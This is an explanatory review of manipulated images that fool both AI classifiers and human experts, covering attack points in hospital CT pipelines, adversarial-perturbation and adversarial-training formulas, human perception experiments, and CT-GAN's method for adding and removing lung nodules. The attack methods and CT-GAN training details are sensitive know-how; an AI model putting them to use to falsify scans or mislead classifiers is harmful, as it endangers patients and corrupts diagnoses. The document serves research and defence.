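# Manipulated images that deceive both AI systems and human experts

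## How an image reaches an expert, and where it can be altered

Radiologists, passport officers and security camera staff judge images that other people and machines have produced, and AI systems now analyse many of the same images. Over the past decade or so, researchers have altered CT scans, mammograms, X-rays and passport photographs, and generated fake ones, to test whether software and specialists would draw the same false conclusion. Much of this work concerns medicine. A hospital scan passes through several computers before a doctor sees it, and someone could alter it at any of them.

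In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used software to add and remove lung tumours in CT scans. They write that the likely motives for such tampering include insurance fraud, sabotaging another company's research and falsifying research evidence. They also describe extortion, in which the attacker alters a few of a hospital's scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. How often this happens outside the laboratory is unknown. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (Chingarande, 2026), an ethical analysis of fabricated clinical evidence, does not claim that it is common.

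### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

During a CT (computed tomography) scan of the chest, an X-ray source turns around the patient while detectors on the far side record one-dimensional projections, as *A Survey of Soft Computing Approaches in Biomedical Imaging* describes. Nobody can make a diagnosis from these raw measurements, so a computer has to calculate a viewable image from them. This step is called reconstruction, and some scanners now use a trained neural network for it.

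Interference at this stage would alter the raw data before the scanner's software turns them into an image. A legitimate technique from PET scanning, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body, suggests how this could work. In *Evaluation of a method based on synthetic data inserted into raw data*, researchers calculated the signal that small artificial spheres would have produced in the scanner, added it to real raw data and ran the usual reconstruction. The calculation allowed for the scanner's blur and noise, and the finished images went to the console like any others. The researchers had the manufacturer's software functions, which an intruder might not have. For CT, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) examines a different danger, that tiny changes to the measurements cause large changes in the recovered image.

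In *Know Your Enemy*, a risk survey conducted with Israel's largest health maintenance organisation, Mahler, Nissim and colleagues (2018) identify the host control PC, the computer that runs the scanner, as the most vulnerable part of a CT system. It holds the scan settings, and the results leave the scanner through it. They judged that an attacker who altered those results skilfully would leave very little for anyone to notice. An attacker could also attach an unaltered scan to the wrong patient. In *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices*, Mahler, Elovici and Shahar (2020) later listed 23 potential attacks on imaging devices, eight of them new. The list describes possible attacks rather than recorded incidents. The researchers found the new ones by studying diagrams of generic machines, and a panel of four security specialists estimated the likelihoods.

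The technologist is the first person who could notice that an image has been altered. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), describes the normal workflow. The technologist examines the new image, may add notes, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital network that stores medical images and delivers them to readers. This check should catch a blurred scan but would probably miss a plausible extra nodule (a small round growth in the lung), because the technologist has nothing to compare it with.

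If someone later became suspicious of an image, a hospital that still had the raw measurements could repeat the reconstruction and compare the results. This would not reveal the change if the attacker had altered the measurements themselves. Hospitals also do not always keep the measurements. *Greening computed tomography*, a position paper from the CT section of the Italian society of radiology, accepts that departments may delete raw data after a set period once the final report is valid. *Understanding Photon-Counting CT*, a review of a newer type of scanner, recommends archiving the underlying data in some cases, but for clinical reasons, since doctors may want to compute further images from them.

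The scan leaves the scanner's workstation as a set of files in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. Each file holds pixels and details such as the patient's name and the time of the scan. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish data in motion, which are files in transit or open in a program's memory, from data at rest, which are files in storage. No person looks at a scan in transit, so only software could detect a change there. DICOM does not require hospitals to use such software. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that the standard makes user authentication optional and recommends encryption without enforcing it.

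In January 2026 the same team searched the internet for DICOM services. Filtering out decoy servers and other false readings cut the apparent exposure by 39%, leaving 3,979 vulnerable deployments. All of them lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. On a server that also lacks authorisation controls, an outsider could store a falsified record. Yaben and colleagues did not test this because, for ethical reasons, they only opened a connection and checked that the server responded.

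An attacker has longer to alter a stored scan than one in transit, and an archive cannot forbid all changes because staff sometimes need to reject a poor image or correct an entry made under the wrong examination. Cawthra and colleagues rate unauthorised alteration of stored data as moderately likely in a system without protections, and they warn that clinicians may not detect it. They rate insiders' abuse of legitimate access as more likely. An administrator who reviewed the access logs might catch either, but the guide lists poor logging and monitoring among the widespread weaknesses. An attacker who controls the central server has access to every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can affect only what that radiologist opens, and a colleague who opened the same scan elsewhere would see the unaltered version.

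An AI program may have analysed the chest scan before the radiologist opens it. The program searches a copy of the file for signs of disease and returns results, such as a circle around a suspected nodule or a risk score, which the radiologist sees beside or on top of the image. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), an attacker who fooled the program could suppress a detection, trigger a false alert or shift a risk estimate without visibly corrupting the image, and the threat may grow as hospitals connect AI more closely to their PACS. A radiologist can check a false circle against the tissue under it, but has no such prompt when a circle is missing. The radiologist then writes a report, and the doctor who ordered the scan often acts on the report alone.

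### Three kinds of manipulation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to push a model towards a wrong answer. A content edit adds or removes something meaningful in a real image, such as a tumour. A synthetic image is generated entirely by a model and does not show a real scene or patient.

To see how an attacker computes a perturbation, suppose that a model examines an image x and assigns a probability to each possible label. The attacker chooses a wrong label t, such as "no nodule", and looks for the change d that solves this problem:

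maximise p(t | x + d) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here p(t | x + d) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label t after the attacker adds d to the image. The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. This attack is targeted because it aims for a particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews more than two dozen attack methods. Many of them use the model's gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of the wrong label. Each shift alone has almost no effect, but a CT slice has at least 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144, and that many small shifts in the harmful direction can add up to a large change in the output.

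*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites attacks that reduced the accuracy of brain tumour classification from 87% to below 12%. Researchers still debate why trained models are so sensitive to such attacks. One explanation, mentioned in NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can train a substitute, compute the perturbation on that and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model or person it was not computed for.

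Researchers usually set the budget with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it measures change over the whole image. If every pixel in a 512-by-512 slice becomes one unit brighter, the L-infinity norm is 1 and the L2 norm is 512. If only one pixel changes, by 512 units, both norms are 512.

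Neither norm measures how much a change matters to a doctor. For example, replacing a nodule that covers 160 pixels with lung tissue 800 units darker would have an L2 norm of about 10,100. A barely visible shift of 20 units in every pixel of the slice would have a slightly larger L2 norm, about 10,200. The L-infinity norm separates the two edits, at 800 against 20, but it would also be 800 for a single stray pixel that is 800 units too bright and has no clinical importance.

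Content edits and synthetic images usually come from generative models, and two families of these matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates whether each one is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's parameters so that it makes fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator's so that the discriminator makes more. After training, the developers keep only the generator. As Mirsky and colleagues explain, a variant called a conditional GAN can also fill in a blanked-out region of a real image to match its surroundings, which is what a content edit requires.

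A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. Its developers add random noise to real images in many small steps, until only noise is left, and the model learns to estimate the noise in each image it receives. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step until the image is clean. If the training images had captions, a written description can guide this process. To edit an existing image, the user adds noise to all or part of it and has the model remove the noise under a new description. Any untouched parts keep the result consistent with the original.

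The three kinds can overlap. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* points out that diffusion-guided attacks are not limited to the usual patterns of added noise, so one change might both mislead a classifier and alter what a radiologist sees.

Who is fooled depends partly on the kind of manipulation and partly on where it is made. A small perturbation normally fools only the model, and people still recognise what the image shows, as NIST notes. If an attacker changes the picture inside the viewing program, after the AI has analysed the stored file, the change may fool only the human. A content edit made at the scanner or in the archive reaches both the AI and the radiologist. They may well agree, but their agreement is poor evidence because both have worked from the same false file.

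### Misreading a true image, and correctly reading a false one

An expert can reach a false conclusion by misreading an accurate image, for instance by overlooking a faint nodule, or by correctly reading an image that contains something false. Research on deceptive images often counts both as diagnostic error, even though a radiologist who reports a convincing fabricated nodule has read the image correctly.

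Chingarande illustrates the difference with an invented case. A radiologist sees a 12 mm nodule on a chest X-ray and recommends further investigation. The patient has a biopsy, which carries a 5% risk of a collapsed lung and finds nothing. Weeks later, a security review finds that intruders had inserted synthetic images into the hospital's PACS. Chingarande concludes that expertise does not help against such an image, because the deception is in the evidence, not the reasoning. That seems too strong, since an experienced radiologist may notice that a nodule is absent from a recent earlier scan, or that a synthetic chest does not match the patient's known anatomy. But these clues come from outside the image, and there are few of them when the patient has no earlier scans.

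The two errors need different defences. Training, more time, a second reader or better software can reduce misreading. They do much less against false content, since a second competent radiologist will see the same fabricated nodule. To guard against false content, the hospital needs to establish the file's integrity (that nobody has changed it since a given moment) and its provenance (where it came from and what was done to it), for example with a digital signature. These checks don't stop a tired radiologist from missing a real nodule. A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing. If a scanner signed its images after reconstruction, an image would get a valid signature even if an attacker had already changed the raw measurements behind it.

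An invisible perturbation usually counts as misreading. The radiologist still sees the true evidence and is misled only by following the software's wrong output. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Content edits and synthetic images put false evidence in front of the radiologist, whether or not an AI system is used.

### Sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUC

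Experiments on deceptive images commonly report three measures of accuracy, including sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a detection program gives each of nine scans a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above 0.5. The four altered scans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five authentic ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Sensitivity is the share of altered scans flagged, here three out of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of authentic scans flagged, here one out of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would raise sensitivity to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 40%.

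The AUC, or area under the curve, combines all thresholds in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered scan scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. In the example, the altered scan scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

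These figures mean little unless we know what question the reader or program had to answer. In a diagnostic test, sensitivity might be the share of cancers found. In an authenticity judgement, a decision about whether an image is real, it is the share of fakes found. A radiologist can do well at one task and badly at the other. When altered scans are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct detections. If an attacker had changed one scan in 10,000, the example program, with its threshold at 0.5, would flag about 2,000 authentic scans and still have a one-in-four chance of missing the altered one.

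## Small image changes that alter what ordinary viewers see

A perturbation that makes a network label a cat as a dog normally leaves a person still seeing a cat. But experiments since 2018 have found that such perturbations can also affect human vision. Researchers had assumed for several years that they didn't, and nobody had tested this thoroughly. The effects range from a bias of a few percentage points to most viewers putting a picture in the wrong category, depending mostly on which network computed the perturbation and how much change the researchers allowed.

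### A glimpse of a picture

An attacker cannot obtain a gradient from a person's brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each perturbation against ten networks together, because a perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool one that the attacker has never seen. In effect, they treated the human viewer as another unseen network. They also put a blurring layer in front of the networks to imitate the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. This kept the perturbations from depending on detail too fine for a viewer to see.

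The 38 participants sorted pictures from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, to interrupt further processing, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small extra effect can show up in the error rate. The alterations could change each colour value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could notice a change of that size, but an unhurried viewer would generally still name the original object.

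The researchers also added each perturbation to the same picture upside down, as a control, because any added pattern makes a picture harder to see and could increase errors. The flipped version has the same size, contrast and texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. A dark streak that broke the outline of a cat's ear might now fall on the carpet. The upright perturbations fooled two networks that had not been used to compute them between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the category and condition, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers. If people also make more errors with the upright version, the cause must be the way the perturbation fits that particular picture.

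People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment as the first of five and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Not everyone showed it; with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did.

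The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that the upright perturbation causes errors by hiding detail. An upright perturbation might cover the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers parts that matter less. Viewers would then make more mistakes without seeing anything dog-like. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog pictures, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation, against 8.9% with the control. They accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original result.

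Another condition in the 2018 experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers perturbed a picture of something else, for example an aeroplane, towards "dog" or "cat", with a slightly higher perturbation limit of 40, and offered only those two answers. Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not favour either answer. In all three pairs of categories, participants chose the target more than half the time, so the perturbations must have contained something that people associate with the target. The bias was clear in the fastest third of answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

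Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fooled hurried viewers but not unhurried ones. They had little evidence about unhurried viewing. They looked at the pictures and surveyed 13 participants by email about one image, a spider that many participants had mistaken for a snake.

### Two copies, with no time limit

The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The researchers showed viewers two copies of one picture with different perturbations and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so the object itself could not determine their choice. Asking viewers to name the object would have hidden any weaker influence from the perturbations, because with unlimited time they would name it correctly.

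They ran this comparison in three forms, each with a weakness that another form covers:

- In Experiment 2, 389 people compared two copies of, for example, a cat picture. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. A perturbation might do this simply by sharpening or blurring the animal.
- In Experiment 3, 396 people saw a picture of something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The unmirrored copies did look more distorted, but a follow-up experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
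- In Experiment 4, 389 people saw one copy perturbed towards "cat" and another towards "truck", or a similar pair. In some blocks they picked the more cat-like copy and in others the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, which distortion alone cannot explain. The drawback is that the question sounds absurd when both pictures show an omelette.

In every experiment, people tended to choose in the direction the networks predicted. The bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance in Experiment 2, and 5 to 7 points above it in Experiments 3 and 4 (95% confidence intervals). It grew as larger changes to the image were allowed, but it was detectable even when no colour value had changed by more than 2.

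At that smallest budget, participants in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to compute the perturbations. The 52% result is distinguishable from guessing only because hundreds of people each made 96 scored choices. When people had to name the object in a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at a budget of 16. The experiments are good evidence that human vision registers these perturbations, but they give little reason to think that a perturbation this small would make someone misidentify an object in plain view.

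To find out what people and networks have in common, the researchers also compared perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbouring patches, and their design is partly inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks can relate distant parts of an image directly. Perturbations from both kinds biased people slightly. When 396 people in Experiment 5 chose between the two directly, they favoured the copies made with self-attention networks by 10 to 13 percentage points. Those perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever copy had the stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

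Veerabadran and colleagues argue that similar wiring cannot be the main explanation, because the less brain-like design worked at least as well. They attribute the effect to higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities that involve many pixels at once, such as the way short edges join into an outline. In their account, people and networks both become sensitive to these regularities, so a perturbation that exploits them in one has some influence on the other. The results fit this explanation, but the edge correlation is too small to confirm it. The artificial eye mattered less than Elsayed and colleagues had suspected, since the later experiments found no reliably strong gain from it.

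Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that a bias of a few points might still matter if a manipulated picture reached a very large audience. Their perturbations made pictures look more like cats, trucks or bottles, but whether the same technique could make a politician's photograph look less trustworthy is an open question.

### Perturbations from networks trained to resist attack

Changing the network that guided the perturbation produced much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online and showed them one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, without the interrupting patterns. Participants then classified each picture as a dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers generated the perturbations with an ordinary version of the ResNet-50 network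 and with versions that had gone through adversarial training.

Ordinary training adjusts a network so that it labels its training images correctly. Adversarial training adjusts it so that it labels them correctly even after an attack:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + d; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, θ its parameters, y the correct label of training image x, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the change d, within a budget ε, that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to make that loss as small as possible. Training repeats these two steps.

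Gaziv and colleagues used the trained networks to guide changes to new pictures. When they used a network trained against perturbations with an L2 budget of 3, and changed the pictures with an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. When the researchers chose a target category in advance, about 60% of reports named it, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on which category people reported, and didn't make them more likely to report the target.

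When the researchers blended the starting picture with a real photograph from the target category, up to the same budget, people's answers did not move towards the target, so the amount of change was not enough by itself. The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which shows that it did not depend on a hurried glance. The method also worked on photographs that the researchers had collected from the internet and social media, where 55% of reports named the target. All these percentages are corrected for inattention, which the researchers estimated from how often each person failed to name a plain circle or triangle.

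The difference probably comes from the features that each kind of training leads a network to use. An ordinary network can use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people ignore. An attacker who alters only the faint patterns can change the network's output while leaving the picture looking the same. During adversarial training, those patterns stop being useful because the simulated attacker can reverse them within the permitted amount of change. The network has to rely on features that are harder to erase, such as the shape of an ear or a wide area of fur. If an attacker is then allowed to make larger changes, the gradient points towards changing those features, and the most efficient way to produce the label "cat" is to draw something that also looks like a cat to people.

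Work on models that predict brain activity supports this account. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), perturbations from standard models looked like meaningless noise. Those from adversarially trained models had to be larger, but made recognisable changes to the picture and transferred well to other models. The researchers intended to use these pictures in later experiments on people. A larger budget in adversarial training is not always better, however. Gaziv and colleagues found that the guide trained against a budget of 3 matched human vision better than one trained against 1, and disrupted people's answers more than one trained against 10 at any given perturbation size.

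### Low-norm does not mean invisible

Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as "low-norm", which can give the wrong impression. Their pictures measure 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all, and each value runs from 0 to 1. Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value:

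30 / √150,528 ≈ 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

This is 7.7% of the full range, or about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. In the experiments with two copies, no value changed by more than 16. Under an L2 budget, the change can also be concentrated where it has the most effect. If the whole change fell on a tenth of the values, the root-mean-square change there would be about 62 out of 255, which is easy to see.

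The changes are "small" compared with the differences between unrelated pictures. Two unrelated photographs in the collection the researchers used are typically about 130 apart in the L2 norm, and random noise with a norm of 30 does not stop people recognising an object. But a viewer who had the original for comparison would notice the alteration. Attacks may be noticeable even when their designers call them imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (2025) gathered more than 30,000 ratings of images from "unrestricted" attacks, which do not have to stay within a norm limit, and found that people could easily tell them from authentic images. Attacks that succeeded more often against models were not harder for people to notice.

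If a change this large gives a dog the eyes and ears of a cat, a person who reports a cat may be reading the altered picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping their perturbations small enough that an unhurried viewer would still name the original object. Gaziv and colleagues scored every answer against the original label, so their 90% includes both misreadings of a dog and correct readings of a picture that no longer looks much like a dog. In this respect, perturbations from adversarially trained networks resemble content edits, except that no person decided what to draw.

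The same difficulty affects tests of the networks. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), researchers attacked a highly robust network and collected the 2,629 small photographs that it then misclassified. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 classified the same pictures, and all four were at least 21% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. Based on these answers, the researchers judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid as tests.

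On a CT slice, the same average change would be more than enough to edit the content. If the display covers a range of 1,500 units, a common setting for lungs, changing every pixel by 7.7% of that range gives an L2 norm of about 59,000. Because the squared L2 norms of separate edits add, a change of that size could remove more than thirty nodules like the one in the earlier example.

### Whether people read images as machines do

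A separate dispute concerns images that researchers made only to fool machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could work out how a machine had classified such images. Many were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were handwritten digits, photographs and computer-generated objects, altered in ways that changed a network's answer. In eight experiments with a total of 1,800 recruits, participants usually had to guess the machine's label, and between 81% and 98% of them did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify.

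Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that the measure counts a person as "above chance" whether they agree with the machine slightly more often than a guesser would or on every image. In the task with 48 images and 48 possible labels, a guesser would average one match, so two matches were enough. Half of those with exactly one match also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the method would count about 45% of them as agreeing with the machine. Of the 335 participants in the study who chose among 48 labels, none agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

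| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract pattern: answer "What is this?" from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
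| Match a label to one of eight images like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: guess which other digit the machine saw | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with an altered corner: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Object with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement, which is above chance in every row. They attribute most of it to educated guessing. A person who sees a fluorescent orange curve will prefer "volcano" to a random label, because volcanoes are sometimes orange. To test this, they offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the picture about as well. Across ten images, agreement was 49.8% when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% when they were plausible, with chance at 25%. Using the most confusable labels made the test harsh, but the network chose from a thousand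 labels that included these and was still more than 99% confident in its answer.

Dujmović and colleagues also made new images that looked like television static, and people and networks chose the same labels for these no more often than expected by chance. They then selected abstract images on which ten networks largely agreed, with a random pair of networks giving the same label more than 90% of the time. When people could choose among plausible alternative labels, they agreed with a network on these images only about 10% of the time.

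The two teams disagree more about how to describe the results than about the data. Zhou and Firestone themselves thought it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, which a network labels "gibbon" after minute changes to every pixel. They point out that a person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a network has to pick a label and cannot express the difference. Above-chance guessing does suggest that people and networks share some visual features. But it is weak evidence that an image could deceive a person, because someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob does not believe it is a bagel.

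Most of the networks in this dispute had ordinary training, so the results are consistent with the failure of ordinary perturbations in Gaziv's experiment. Adversarial training narrows the gap between networks and people but doesn't close it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a GAN to generate 1,008 images that two robust networks confidently labelled differently, for instance as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested matched people's answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the images designed to make it disagree with another network, while the majority view of other participants predicted the same answers 85% to 87% of the time.

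The figure near 50% is weak evidence against the networks. The two networks always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each answer, and the average over the networks had to be 50%. The comparison does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks can therefore find changes that people see, as Gaziv and colleagues demonstrated, and still place the boundaries between categories differently from people.

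### Steering one viewer and not another

People also disagree with each other about ambiguous images, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated handwritten digits with a diffusion model while two classifiers each steered the image towards a different digit, such as "3" and "7". Online participants then named the digits. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. Participants disagreed to some degree about more than half the images.

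The researchers then tuned copies of a classifier to imitate individual participants. A copy tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5% more accurately than a copy tuned to the whole group, and tuning improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 participants.

For the steering experiment, 18 people came to the laboratory in groups of three, and the researchers paired each person with the other two. Each person first named about 500 digits. The researchers then tuned a classifier to each person and used each pair's two classifiers to generate about 180 new digits, meant to look like one number to one member and a different number to the other. The share of digits on which the pair split between the two intended numbers was about 3% higher than in the first round. Among those splits, the share in which each person read the number intended for them rose by about 12%.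 Both increases were statistically reliable.

This is a modest degree of control. The digits were synthetic and ambiguous by design, so neither reader was wrong. Steering someone away from a clearly visible object would be harder. The method also needed hundreds of answers from each person before it could start, and an attacker who wanted to mislead a particular passport officer or radiologist would need a similar record of that person's judgements.

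### Tests closer to expert work

None of these experiments on computed perturbations tested experts on the kind of images they interpret in their work. Elsayed and colleagues recruited people from their own institute. Most of the other researchers recruited members of the public online, and the tasks required no special training.

The experiment closest to clinical images used the method to help people classify images correctly. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used adversarially trained networks to compute perturbations that strengthened the correct category instead of a wrong one. They first tested these on animal photographs shown for 17 milliseconds. Viewers' accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% with an L2 budget of 20, while three standard tools for improving light and contrast had no significant effect.

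They then taught novices to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. The assisted groups began with easier images and strengthened features, and both forms of help faded during training. All learners then took a test on new, unaltered images. The assisted groups scored 60% on moths and 47% on skin lesions, compared with 47% and 38% for the control groups, where guessing would give 25%. On colon tissue, the assisted group's margin above chance was 33% larger than the control group's. Part of the gain came from the choice of easier images, but strengthened features alone raised accuracy on skin lesions from 38% to 45%.

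The project's 521 participants came from an online recruitment service, and the researchers did not test clinicians. But the results suggest that a network can find and exaggerate features that matter for a diagnosis, in a way people can see and learn from. Reversing the sign of the calculation would weaken those features. Talbot and colleagues tested this on animal pictures as a check on the method, but did not try it on skin lesions. They also warn that strong enhancement makes benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary.

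Specialists may be more or less susceptible to these changes than novices. A radiologist can take time over a scan, enlarge part of it and draw on years of practice. But a faint nodule is much easier to add or remove than a dog, and a perturbation might influence an uncertain case more than an obvious one. Elsayed and colleagues give an informal example, which they did not use in their experiment, with a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. The perturbed version looked dog-like even on long inspection.

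In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists each read 720 mammogram examinations and judged whether either breast contained a cancer. The researchers had blurred the images, by a different amount for each radiologist, to compare how well people and machines cope with lost detail. Blurring removes fine detail from the whole image by a fixed rule and is not designed to cause a wrong answer, so the experiment does not show how radiologists would respond to an adversarial perturbation. The alterations that have deceived radiologists in experiments were edits to the content of images, such as tumours added to CT scans.

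## Lung cancer added to and removed from CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues built CT-GAN, which adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them, to test whether specialists would believe the edited scans. They gave the scans to three radiologists and an AI screening model. The radiologists accepted nearly all of the edits before they knew about the attack. Once they knew, they caught some of the added nodules but hardly any of the removals.

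### Completing a masked cube

CT-GAN works on a small part of the scan at a time. A lung scan can contain over 157 million voxels (a voxel is a pixel with depth), and GANs of the time could handle images of about 2 million pixels. The program therefore cuts out a block around the chosen spot and rescales it to a cube 32 voxels on each side. It blanks out a cube in the middle, 16 voxels on each side. A generator fills the gap, and the program returns the block to the scan.

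The generator trains against a discriminator, as in any GAN, but here both networks also receive the surroundings of the gap. Call the original cube x, the cube with its centre blanked out x\*, and the generator's completed version G(x\*). The discriminator D estimates the probability that a completion is fake. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust D so that D(x\*, x) moves towards 0 and D(x\*, G(x\*)) moves towards 1.
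2. Adjust G so that D(x\*, G(x\*)) moves towards 0.

Because D receives x\* together with each candidate, it can learn to reject a nodule that would look real elsewhere but does not fit this spot, for instance because an airway ends abruptly at its edge. For D to accept its output, the generator has to produce tissue that continues the airways, vessels and lung wall around the gap.

Mirsky and colleagues trained two of these GANs, one to inject cancer and one to remove it. They trained the first on 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm across, from a public collection of 888 lung scans. Most nodules under 8 mm are benign, while larger ones may be cancer. They trained the second on 867 spots that contained only benign specks less than 3 mm across. Adding flipped, shifted and rotated copies expanded the two sets to 11,323 and 58,089 examples. The first generator learned only from gaps that had held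 a large nodule, so it fills any gap with one. The second fills any gap with tissue that looks close to normal. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card, and an edit takes milliseconds.

The researchers had also tried a CycleGAN, a type of network that converts whole images from one category to another, such as healthy to diseased. It could not produce realistic cancer in three dimensions. They suspect the anatomy was too complex for the few hundred labelled scans available, and that filling one gap is easier.

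The researchers also tested a simpler method, pasting in ready-made nodules. They cut out ten real cancerous nodules, made the background around each one transparent and had a program paste them into ten healthy scans. They mixed these with ten authentic scans that each contained one nodule, and asked one of the radiologists to identify the fakes. The radiologist caught all ten pasted nodules but wrongly called three of the authentic scans fake.

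Pasting a nodule from one CT scan into another fails because the nodule doesn't match the tissue around it. Tumours usually attach to nearby structures such as the lung wall or an airway, and CT scanners leave local patterns of noise that a person reading the scan can see. The pasted nodules cut across airways, had borders that did not line up and carried noise from the original scan. CT-GAN generates a nodule to fit the surrounding tissue, then adds noise to hide the blur left by rescaling.

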